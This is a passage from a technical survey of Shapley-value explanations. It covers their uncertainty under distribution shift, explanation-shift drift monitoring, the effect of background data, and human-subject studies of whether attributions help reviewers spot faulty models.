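**The assumed feature distribution.** Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, calculate the range of an attribution over a set of possible populations. They assume that the features are independent and take only the values 0 and 1, and allow the frequency $p$ of each to lie anywhere in an interval. In their example, a model returns 1 if at most one of the features $x$, $y$ and $z$ equals 1. For a record in which all three are 0, the attribution of $z$ is

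$$\phi_z=\tfrac16\,p_z\,(3p_x+3p_y-4p_xp_y)$$

With $p_x=p_y=\tfrac12$, the attribution of $z$ is 0.25 if $p_z=\tfrac34$ and 0.08 if $p_z=\tfrac14$. The attributions of $x$ and $y$ only change from 0.19 to 0.15. So $z$ is either the most or the least important feature, depending on the population.

The formula is linear in each frequency separately, so the highest and lowest attributions occur where every frequency is at one end of its interval. Eight features have 256 such combinations of endpoints, which is few enough to check, but the number doubles with each added feature. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attribution can exceed a given threshold is NP-complete even for decision trees, so probably no method is fast in every case.

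They tried the approach on 20 records from the California housing data, with each of the eight features reduced to two values. They estimated the frequencies from five samples and formed a region extending one standard deviation either side of the estimates. Even when each sample contained 12.8% of the data, the full feature ranking for 10 of the 20 records depended on which frequencies in that region they used.

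These ranges cover uncertainty about frequencies but not about dependence. For example, we could apply the same idea to the earlier model $f=x_1+x_2$, where the correlation was 0.8. If we assumed that the features were independent and that their means lay within 0.1 of zero, we would get a range of 1.9 to 2.1 for the attribution of $x_1$ at (2, −2), but the correct conditional value is 3.6.

Work on confidence intervals that allow for dependence is still at an early stage. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* considers only the marginal version and leaves conditional intervals to future work. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* provides them, but not for single predictions.

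### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee without assuming a particular distribution. *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2024) applies it to fast approximations such as FastSHAP, a model trained to produce Shapley values directly. The method predicts how similar the fast result for a record will be to the slower "ground truth" calculation, and puts an interval around that prediction. The guarantee covers the explanation as a whole, whereas an earlier method in *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression* (Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues, 2023) gave a separate guarantee for each feature.

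In the 2024 experiments, Alkhatib and colleagues used 20 public datasets and set aside 20% of each for calibration. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) notes that methods like these need ground-truth explanations for calibration, which may not be available, particularly for images. These methods measure the gap between a fast calculation and a slow one. If the slow one rests on a poor estimate of how features vary together, the fast one can match it closely and both can be wrong.

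The guarantee comes from ranking. Suppose we measure the fast method's error on 999 calibration records and set the limit at the 950th smallest error. If the new record is exchangeable with the calibration records, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has at least a 950 in 1,000, or 95%, chance of falling within the limit. If all 999 calibration records are men and the new one is a woman, the ranks need not be equally likely, and her error could exceed all of theirs.

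Coverage can also fail for a group that does appear in the data. Imagine 10,000 cases, of which 200, or 2%, belong to a small group. The intervals contain the right answer for 9,500 of the others and for nobody in the group:

| | Cases | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 9,500 | 96.9% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The guarantee holds as stated, even though it fails for every member of the group. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this pattern, in which intervals cover one subgroup too rarely and another more often than necessary. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, note that many applications need a prediction to be valid for a given individual, but that no method can guarantee this exactly without assumptions about the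 distribution.

A weaker aim is to guarantee coverage within chosen groups, which *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls perhaps the simplest relaxation. The standard method is to calibrate each group separately, but *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) warns that the results vary a lot when a group has few calibration records. For 95% coverage, the ranking argument needs at least 19 records from the group, because with fewer, even the largest observed error is too low a limit. If a group makes up 2% of cases, it takes about 950 calibration records to get 19 from that group. If the developer has never seen a group, there are no records to calibrate on, and only an infinitely wide interval can guarantee coverage.

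Other recent work lets the interval depend on the input. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) does this for whole types of input, such as text or images, but it still relies on exchangeability.

### Reading a narrow interval

The table lists the attribution each method would give to sex if the training data contained no women. The entries for the tree methods apply to explanations that give zero attribution to a feature the tree never uses.

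| Method | Error covered | Result for sex |
|---|---|---|
| BayesSHAP | Coalitions not evaluated | Width approaches zero with more computation |
| GP-SHAP | Fitted model | Near zero in the reported test |
| Leaf intervals | Outputs of a tree's leaves | Exactly zero, because a tree cannot split on a constant feature |
| RoSHAP with trees | Resampling and refitting | Zero in every refit, because resampling men never produces a woman |
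| Range over possible populations | Feature frequencies | Zero if the fitted model ignores sex |
| Conformal prediction | Gap between fast and slow calculations | No guarantee for women |

A narrow BayesSHAP interval means that running the software for longer would barely change the attribution. A narrow interval across refitted models means that other models trained on the same population would give similar attributions. An attribution of zero for sex may correctly describe a deployed tree that never uses it, but it isn't evidence that the tree's predictions suit women or that sex has no effect on the disease.

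Wide intervals are easier to interpret than narrow ones because they are a reason to distrust the attribution, whatever the source of error. Before relying on a narrow interval, an auditor should check how many training and calibration records share the input's unusual value or combination of values. In the diabetes test, an auditor who counted the training records by sex would have found no women.

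## Monitoring a deployed model by how its explanations change

An auditor can compare the attributions for thousands of this month's records, as a group, with those for the records the developer used to validate the model. If the two groups of attributions differ, the inputs have changed in a way that affects the model. This is probably the strongest case for using attributions under distribution shift, because the individual attributions need not be accurate.

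Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed comparing the distributions of a fixed model's attributions on reference data and on new data, and called a difference between them an explanation shift. The method doesn't require outcomes, so a lender can use it before learning which borrowers default, which may take years.

### The detector

The method has four steps:

1. Compute attributions for reference records that the model did not see in training, and for the new records.
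2. Label the reference records 0 and the new records 1.
3. Train a classifier on part of this combined set to predict the label from the attributions alone.
4. Test the classifier on the rest.

The test score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random new record above a random reference record. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them completely. If the classifier is a logistic regression, its coefficients also indicate which features' attributions changed. The reference records have to be ones the deployed model was not trained on, because a model can fit its training records so closely that their attributions differ from those of new records even without a shift.

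### A change that no single feature shows

Suppose two features are independent and standard normal in the training data, and the model returns their product, $f=x_1x_2$. Each feature averages zero, so knowing only one of them leaves the expected output at zero. Hence

$$v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=0,\qquad \phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12x_1x_2$$

In the new data, the features have a correlation of 0.2. Each is still standard normal, so checking one column at a time doesn't reveal the change. But the average of $x_1x_2$ is now 0.2, and the average attribution of each feature rises from 0 to 0.1. With 50,000 records in each set, the standard error of that difference is about 0.003.

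Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, ran this example with gradient-boosted trees and TreeSHAP. They compared distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-values were 0.33 and 0.60 for the two features, showing no sign of a change, but below $10^{-147}$ for the two attributions.

Testing the predictions would also have detected the shift. The prediction is the sum of the two attributions, so its average moves by the same amount relative to its spread. The 2023 paper lists prediction-based tests among those that detect this kind of shift.

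In another of its examples, the prediction test fails to detect the shift. The model is $f=x_1+x_2$, with $x_1$ uniform between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ uniform between 1 and 2. In the new data the two ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but the average attribution of $x_1$ rises by 1 and that of $x_2$ falls by 1. However, checking the values of either feature alone would also reveal this change.

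Attributions have a clearer advantage when the two ideas are combined. Suppose $f=x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ with four independent standard normal features, and in the new data the first pair has a correlation of 0.2 and the second pair −0.2. Each feature's own distribution stays the same, the average prediction stays at zero, and the variance of the predictions rises by only 4%. But the average attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise by 0.1, and those of $x_3$ and $x_4$ fall by 0.1.

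The journal version, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025), also gives a less convincing example, in which the model is linear and only the correlation between features changes. In a linear model, a feature's marginal attribution depends only on that feature's own value, so its distribution does not change when only the correlation does. The derivation finds a shift because it uses conditional Shapley values and recalculates them with the new correlation. To do the same, an auditor would first have to estimate the new correlation.

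### Results against simpler monitors

The doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares the detector with seven other monitors in two experiments. The first uses simulated data with the response $x_1x_2+x_3$ and gradually raises the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The second uses US income data and gradually adds people from an ethnic group that was absent from the training data. The model did not use ethnicity as a feature. The table shows the correlation between each monitor's reading and the size of the shift.

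| Monitor | Changing correlation | New group, logistic model | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, classifier (explanation shift) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Attributions, ranking of features | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Inputs, KS test | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, KS test | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
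| Predictions, classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Uncertainty of the model | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Explanation shift is the only monitor that does very well in all three columns, but the Wasserstein distance between predictions comes close. This distance measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to produce the other. For the new group, the KS test on the raw inputs does as well as explanation shift.

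The 0.18 for the classifier on raw inputs probably reflects the classifier's limits more than a lack of information in the inputs. The attribution detector was a logistic regression, and if the input classifier was one too, it could respond only to changes in averages, which a new correlation does not cause. A more flexible classifier could have learned to use the product $x_1x_2$. When the same fixed calculation produces all the attributions, they cannot contain more information than the inputs about which set a record came from. They can only make a difference easier to find, or filter out differences that the model ignores.

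That filtering is useful when a feature the model never uses shifts, because a test on the inputs raises an alarm while the feature's marginal attributions stay at zero. In the thesis, the shift barely affected decision trees with only one or two levels of splits, and its effect grew with more complex models.

The AUCs are more informative than the coefficients in the table about how small a shift each monitor can detect, because a reading can rise steadily with the shift and still be indistinguishable from noise when the shift is a realistic size. In a test where half the new records came from an unseen group, 42 combinations of model and detector gave AUCs between 0.52 and 0.63. The highest possible AUC was about 0.75, because the other half resembled the reference data and no classifier could have distinguished the two.

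Mougan Navarro also trained models on Californian census records from 2014 and applied the detector to every state's records from 2018. For the employment model, the detector's AUC was below 0.60 everywhere except Puerto Rico, where the main features were citizenship and military service. For the income model, Puerto Rico again stood out, but the main feature was place of birth. Both results compare California with Puerto Rico, so the detector was responding to how each model used the data as well as to how the populations differed.

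The poor results for feature rankings matter because monitoring products use such rankings. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial service that ranks features by attribution in the training data and in new data, then scores how well the two rankings match. The score stays the same if every attribution in the new data doubles, because the ranking does not change.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, report a more serious failure of this kind. They added noise to the test data for tree-based models, including one trained on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending risk, and compared the top features by average absolute TreeSHAP value before and after. The ranking could stay stable while the false positive rate rose for protected groups. This is a good reason not to treat a stable ranking as a sign of a healthy model, but it doesn't refute explanation shift, which compares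 whole distributions of attributions.

Their remedy is to run several monitors and call for an audit if any of them raises an alarm. This covers more kinds of failure but also produces more false alarms. Four independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would together have a rate of about 19%.

### What an alarm means

The 2022 paper presented explanation shift as a better indicator of falling accuracy. The later versions withdraw that claim and state that the method cannot predict a loss of performance. For example, if a recession makes the same kinds of borrowers default more often, the predictions get worse while the inputs, the model and the attributions stay the same. Attributions can also shift without accuracy falling, as in the example with the swapped ranges, where the model's formula remains correct.

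Even when a problem is real, the right response depends on its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the same shift may call for retraining if the population has changed, or for repairing a table or data pipeline if the records are faulty. A sudden fall in recorded incomes could mean that applicants are poorer or that one branch has started entering monthly figures instead of annual ones.

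### Why the attributions need not be accurate

If two sets of records come from the same population, any fixed calculation has the same distribution on both, even if it explains the model poorly. An error that adds 5 to every attribution, or doubles them all, doesn't affect the comparison. Random errors average out over many records. Suppose an attribution and the noise added by the estimator each have a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 records, the noise raises the standard error of the average only from 0.01 to 0.014, so a shift of 0.1 would still be obvious.

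The calculation must be the same for both sets of records. If the reference records are also the estimator's background data and the new records are not, exact matching treats the two sets differently, as it did with the record (5, 1).

Inaccurate attributions can still hide a shift or lead the auditor to the wrong feature. Exact matching on data without repeated values gives all features equal shares, so comparing its attributions amounts to comparing predictions. If an estimator gives half the credit to an irrelevant feature, the detector may correctly signal a change, but its coefficients would also point to that feature.

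### Twenty unusual cases among 10,000

Averaging over many records makes the method robust, but it also hides small groups. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 new cases are of a kind the model has never seen, and that the attribution of some feature is three standard deviations higher for them. Measured in standard deviations, the overall average moves by

$$\frac{20}{10{,}000}\times 3=0.006,\qquad\text{with a standard error of}\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}000}}=0.01$$

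The effect is smaller than the random variation in the average. It would reach two standard errors if about 67 of the 10,000 cases were novel. If the rate stayed at 0.2%, the auditor would need about 110,000 cases to reach that threshold, and by then the model would have scored about 220 people of the unfamiliar kind.

A different test helps only if it doesn't average over everyone. The table assumes normally distributed attributions and, for the AUC, a reference set of 10,000 records.

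| Test | Effect of the 20 cases | Variation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all cases | 0.006 | Standard error 0.01 |
| KS test, largest gap | 0.0017 | Exceeds 0.0136 in 5% of samples |
| AUC, if the classifier recognises all 20 | 0.501 | Standard error 0.004 |
| Number of cases more than 4 standard deviations above average | About 3.5 expected, instead of 0.3 | 3 or more in about 1 sample in 240 |
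| Average within a group that contains only the 20 | 3 | Standard error 0.22 |

The AUC row applies directly to the explanation shift detector. Even if the detector's classifier picked out every novel case, its AUC would barely rise, because the other 9,980 new records look like the reference data.

Counting extreme values is much more sensitive, and with a threshold of three such cases it would detect the group about two times in three. But the auditor must know how often extreme values normally occur. Real attributions often have heavier tails than a normal distribution, and 10,000 reference records are too few to estimate the frequency of something expected once in 30,000. An auditor can avoid needing this frequency by ranking all 20,000 attributions together. Without a shift, the five highest would all belong to new records one time in 32, so that result would suggest a shift but not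 prove it.

Testing subgroups separately works best if the novel cases share a recorded characteristic, such as a new branch or product. An auditor who tests 1,000 subgroups should require a difference of about 4.1 standard errors to allow for the number of tests. A subgroup containing only the 20 novel cases would differ by 13 standard errors, well above that threshold. If the subgroup also contained 180 ordinary cases, the difference would fall to 4.2 standard errors, just above the threshold.

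An auditor who counts extreme values of one attribution at a time would miss 20 copies of the earlier input (2, −2), because neither of its marginal attributions, 2 and −2, is unusual on its own. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the pair is 40, whereas the largest among 10,000 ordinary records would typically be about 18. In this example, the auditor could calculate the distance from the inputs alone.

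### The choice of background data

A change in attributions may also come from the explanation method's own settings. Recall that the marginal attribution in a linear model is

$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\mu_j)$$

where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient and $\mu_j$ the feature's mean in the background data. Consider a credit score that rises by 0.2 points for every \$1,000 of income, and an applicant who earns \$50,000. If the background records have an average income of \$60,000, income gets an attribution of −2. If the average is \$40,000, it gets +2. The model, the applicant and the score are the same in both cases. Only the comparison group differs, and the average prediction $\phi_0$ falls by 4 to compensate.

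Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, show a related effect with simulated patients. They created two datasets with three groups of patients. In the first, the outcome was $x_1+0.2x_2$ for everyone. In the second, one group of 5,000 followed a different formula, in which the two features interact. They then explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of another group, where the model behaved identically in both datasets. SHAP gave both features positive attributions in the first dataset. In the second, $x_1$ had a larger attribution and $x_2$ had a negative one.

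The same thing happened with both trained neural networks and the exact formulas, so training errors did not cause it. SHAP mixes the patient's values with those of distant patients, so how the model behaves far from this patient affects the explanation. Unlike in the income example, the model had changed, though not near this patient.

Gajewski and colleagues regard this dependence as a flaw. Their alternative, VARSHAP, varies the features slightly around the record and measures how much the variance of the output falls when each feature is held fixed. Its attributions for the patient were more consistent across the two datasets. But for a linear model with the independent perturbations they propose, the size of a VARSHAP attribution is the squared coefficient times the variance of the perturbation, which does not depend on the record. An applicant with an income of \$50,000 and one with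 \$5 million would therefore get the same attribution for income. This correctly describes the model's local sensitivity, but it doesn't show that the second applicant is unusual.

### Updating the background after a shift

A team that notices a shift may replace its background data with recent records so that explanations compare applicants with their current peers. That is sensible for individual explanations, but it can disable the monitor. Suppose the mean of feature $j$ has moved from $\mu_j$ to $\mu_j+\delta$. Averaged over the new records, the attributions are

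$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\bigl[\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)\bigr]=\beta_j\delta}_{\text{old background}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb E\bigl[\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j-\delta)\bigr]=0}_{\text{updated background}}$$

The reference records also average zero when explained against the old background. What the monitor finds therefore depends on which attributions it compares:

| Background for reference records | Background for new records | Difference in average attribution |
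|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | $\beta_j\delta$ |
| Updated | Updated | $\beta_j\delta$ |
| Old | Updated | 0 |

The last row describes a team that stored its original attributions and compares them with new ones. If the feature's distribution has shifted by $\delta$ without changing shape, its old and new attributions have identical distributions, so no test comparing them can detect the shift. It is visible only in $\phi_0$, which has risen by $\beta_j\delta$. The team should therefore also record $\phi_0$ and explain both sets of inputs again with the same background. Both sets also need the same background when the model is nonlinear, although the size of the difference can then depend on which background the team chooses.

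Changing the background can also cause a false alarm. Many users keep only about 100 background records to save computing time. If two random samples of 100 are drawn from an unchanged population, their means for a given feature typically differ by 0.14 standard deviations, and swapping one sample for the other moves every attribution of that feature by the corresponding amount. Between the means of two sets of 10,000 records, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.014 standard deviations, so the swap would look like a shift of ten standard errors.

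Frequent updates can hide gradual drift. If each month's records serve as both the background and the reference set for the next month, a drift of 0.01 standard deviations a month stays within the noise in each comparison. After two years it adds up to 0.24 standard deviations, which a comparison with the original data would easily detect.

### Explaining why the average prediction moved

After a monitor raises an alarm, the model's owner often wants to know why its predictions have changed overall. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley formula to explain the change. The "players" are changes in the make-up of the population instead of the features of one record.

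One example is a decision tree that predicts the probability of approving a loan. It gives 0.2 to people without a job, 0.4 to employed people earning under \$50,000 and 0.9 to other employed people. Between two periods, the share of applicants with a job rises from 60% to 80%, and the share of employed applicants who earn under \$50,000 falls from 50% to 30%.

| Employment rate | Share of low earners | Average prediction |
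|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.47 |
| New | Old | 0.56 |
| Old | New | 0.53 |
| New | New | 0.64 |

The change in employment adds 0.09 if it comes first and 0.11 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.10. The change in earnings adds 0.06 if it comes first and 0.08 if it comes second, so its value is 0.07. Together they account for the whole increase of 0.17.

For a forest of many trees, the method analyses each tree and selects the one that leaves the least of the shift unexplained. For other models, it grows a substitute tree for the purpose. Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 shifts between US states and years in census data. For every type of model, it left less than 6% of the change unexplained on average. In a breast cancer dataset, a forest's predicted rate of malignancy fell by 25.3 percentage points between earlier and later cases. Using the best of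 the forest's 100 trees, the method left 0.4% of that fall unexplained and attributed most of the fall to a single change in one cell measurement.

ShapShift has an advantage over the marginal calculation because it changes the proportions of subgroups instead of combining feature values from different people. This means the model never has to score an implausible record. However, the method needs records from both periods in each subgroup. For example, the share of low earners among employed applicants is undefined if nobody in the first period had a job.

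Changes that affect only a small group are hard to detect here too. If the predictions for 20 of 10,000 applicants all went from 0 to 1, the average prediction would move by only 0.002. Bewley and colleagues note that the largest values nearly always belong to splits near the top of the tree, which affect the most data. They also cite methods that search for regions of the input space where a shift affects the model. Those methods would be a better starting point for an auditor looking for a small group.

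ShapShift's attributions do not explain individual decisions. In the loan example, an unemployed applicant would have received a prediction of 0.2 in both periods. The values of 0.10 and 0.07 explain why the bank now approves more loans, but neither contributed to that applicant's prediction.

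## People checking models with attributions: animal classifiers and fraud cases

After a monitoring alarm or a complaint from an applicant, a person usually reviews individual cases. The reviewer sees the input, the model's output and perhaps its attributions, and must judge whether to trust the model on that case. Finding out whether accurate attributions help with this judgment requires experiments with people.

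### Planted faults in image classifiers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether 15 attribution methods, including KernelSHAP, revealed faults planted in image classifiers. One fault was giving a model inputs of a kind it had not been trained on.

For this test, the researchers used small pictures of clothing. They computed attributions for each picture from a model trained on clothing and from models trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A digit model has no correct answer for a picture of a shirt, so a reviewer would hope its attributions look wrong. The researchers measured how closely the other models' attributions resembled the clothing model's. They used the structural similarity index, which scores how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images, and the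 rank correlation, which compares how two sets of attributions rank the pixels.

| Model applied to clothing | KernelSHAP, visual similarity | KernelSHAP, rank correlation | Visual similarity, all 15 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on digits | 0.41 | 0.034 | 0.41 to 0.92 |
| Trained on birds and dogs | 0.72 | 0.067 | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.38 | −0.045 | 0.12 to 0.87 |

A follow-up study, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), treats similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On that scale, KernelSHAP's heatmaps from the bird-and-dog model are fairly similar to the right ones, and those from the other two models are only weakly similar. The 2020 paper concludes that judging such heatmaps by eye can mislead. It names the ImageNet model as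 a clear case of visual similarity, which is odd because 12 of the 15 methods scored lowest with that model.

The rank correlations for KernelSHAP are all close to zero, so the attributions were ranked differently even where the pictures looked alike. An auditor could not easily use a low correlation as a warning sign, because computing it requires a second model trained on the right kind of data. It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the unfamiliar inputs, because KernelSHAP used only 1,000 samples per explanation. The published comparison also does not include two models that were both trained on clothing, which would show how much the rankings vary when the inputs are familiar to both.

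KernelSHAP did better when the model relied on the wrong part of the image. The researchers put all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest and all the birds in front of a sky, and the model learned to recognise the backgrounds. KernelSHAP's attributions had a similarity of 0.78 to those expected from a model that uses only the background, which was the lowest score of the 15 methods but still high. A heatmap can highlight a suspicious background, but when a whole input is unlike the training data, there may be no particular part to highlight.

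### What 54 reviewers relied on

The same paper reports an experiment with 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and attribution heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell. The model could recognise ten breeds, and in the out-of-distribution condition the dogs belonged to other breeds.

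Participants did not recommend the model in that condition, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The model had to answer with one of its ten breeds, so every answer was wrong, and anyone who recognised the dog could see this without the heatmaps. Participants also relied mainly on the predictions to reject a model trained on random labels and one whose last layer had been reset. Someone reviewing a loan or a suspected fraud usually doesn't know the right answer, so they can't spot a bad model this way. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to tasks in which reviewers have no expertise.

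The condition with planted backgrounds is a better test of the heatmaps. The test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so the predictions were probably mostly right and gave little away. The average ratings were:

| Attribution method | Sound model | Model that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

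With the first two methods, people rated the faulty model much lower than the sound one, so the heatmaps probably helped. With the third, they rated the faulty model slightly higher. But every participant saw heatmaps, so the study cannot show how people would have done without them.

All three methods use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and none computes Shapley values. The researchers grouped SHAP with the methods that approximate the gradient and chose the plain gradient to represent that group. The gradient is a poor substitute for SHAP on unusual inputs. In a linear model, a feature's gradient is the same for every record, whereas its marginal Shapley value grows in size as the feature moves away from its mean. A reviewer might therefore notice an extreme record from its Shapley values but not from its gradients.

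### Faults that reviewers were not told about

Most auditors do not know in advance which fault to look for, so the 2022 follow-up tested whether explanations reveal a fault that the reviewer has not been told about. The researchers trained models on hand and knee X-rays and on pictures of dogs. In some of the training sets, they gave every image of one class a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background, and the models learned to use this as a shortcut.

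When a hand X-ray contained the tag, heatmaps from models that relied on the tag highlighted it clearly, scoring 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap across four attribution methods. But heatmaps from models that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a reviewer could wrongly suspect a sound model. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate models, again from 1 to 5, and told only some of them about the possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings for models that relied on a shortcut.

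| Explanation shown | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations lowered the ratings somewhat, and the paper marks all three differences as statistically significant for people who had not been told about the shortcuts. But a median of 3 is not a rejection, and the only median below 3 came from people who knew about the shortcuts and saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies. A reviewer has to name the suspected fault before using these scores, which is a serious limitation with out-of-distribution inputs because auditors often can't predict how the next unfamiliar input will be unusual.

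Later that year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disputed the pessimistic conclusion and criticised the follow-up's similarity scores as hard to interpret. One of these scores measures how similar the heatmaps from faulty and sound models are on images without the shortcut, and a high score means that the heatmaps don't reveal the fault. In a constructed example, the score barely distinguished ideal heatmaps (0.991) from pure noise (0.996).

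They instead trained a classifier to decide from a heatmap whether the model behind it relied on a shortcut. For each type of shortcut, they trained 100 models with it and 100 without, and kept 30 of each for testing. With heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on images of flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on images of three-dimensional shapes. It did about as well on the three-dimensional shapes even when the image did not contain the shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class, although a human would see no obvious sign of the shortcut in these heatmaps.

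So the heatmaps contained information about the fault that people probably could not see, which is consistent with the success of automated monitoring. But the classifier in the reply had learned from 140 models, half of them with the same type of shortcut it was later tested on. An auditor with one deployed model and an unknown fault has no such training set. Neither the follow-up nor the reply tested Shapley values.

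### Eight kinds of Shapley explanation in 3,735 case reviews

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, from April 2026, tested Shapley values with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. They completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, which covered card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and pregnancy risks.

For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the record's feature values. Depending on the condition, they also saw one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation or none. Each explanation combined a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

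The eight kinds differ in what replaces an unknown feature. Besides the marginal and conditional versions, the study included:

- two fixed replacements, zero and the feature's mean;
- a uniform version, which draws from a fixed range of values;
- a joint-marginal version, which draws each unknown feature separately;
- a counterfactual version, which uses altered records that lead to a different prediction;
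- a filtered version, which uses only records with certain model outputs.

The table gives the effect of each kind of explanation compared with no explanation. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the published estimates and standard errors.

| Kind | Odds of a correct decision | Odds of higher confidence | Median review time, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
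| Zero | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 1.16 (1.07–1.26) |
| Mean | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) |
| Uniform | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 1.11 (1.02–1.21) |
| Marginal | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.06 (0.97–1.16) |
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.05 (0.97–1.13) |
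| Counterfactual | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) |
| Filtered | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 1.04 (0.95–1.14) |

No kind of explanation clearly improved accuracy, but the intervals are wide. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without explanations, the interval for the conditional version would allow anything from 73% to 85% with them. The study therefore rules out a large improvement, but not a useful gain of a few percentage points or a similar loss.

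The effect on confidence is clearer. If 40% of reviews had strong confidence without an explanation, the conditional version would raise this to about 51%. The paper's abstract says that explanations consistently increased confidence, which slightly overstates the result. All eight estimates are above 1, but only four of the intervals exclude 1. After a standard correction for testing eight kinds of explanation, the filtered version would no longer be statistically significant, but the mean, conditional and counterfactual versions would be.

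The paper presents this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. That is plausible, but higher confidence with unchanged accuracy doesn't prove it. The evidence would be more direct if reviewers who saw explanations followed the model's wrong outputs more often than reviewers who didn't.

The effects of the model's own errors are more worrying for unusual inputs. Each additional unit of error in the model's score was associated with 81% lower odds of a correct decision, but only 20% lower odds of higher confidence. Confidence depended more on the model's uncertainty. Each additional unit of uncertainty was associated with 56% lower odds of higher confidence and almost no change in accuracy. If a model gives an unfamiliar case a confident but wrong score, we should therefore expect many reviewers to be wrong too, without feeling much less sure.

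### Explanations from a network that imitates Shapley values

The explanations in this study came from a neural network trained to produce the attributions directly, as in FastSHAP, because a separate Shapley calculation for each case would be too slow for a live fraud system. Researchers call such a network an amortized explainer, because the slow computation happens once, during training, and is spread over all later explanations.

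There are several ways to train one. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) computes Shapley values for a set of training examples and teaches the network to predict them. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) uses noisy estimates as training targets, including those from KernelSHAP. The case-review study trained its network on the value function, by minimising

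$$\mathbb E_X\left[\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Bigl(v_X(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{j\in S}\hat\phi_j(X)\Bigr)^2\right]$$

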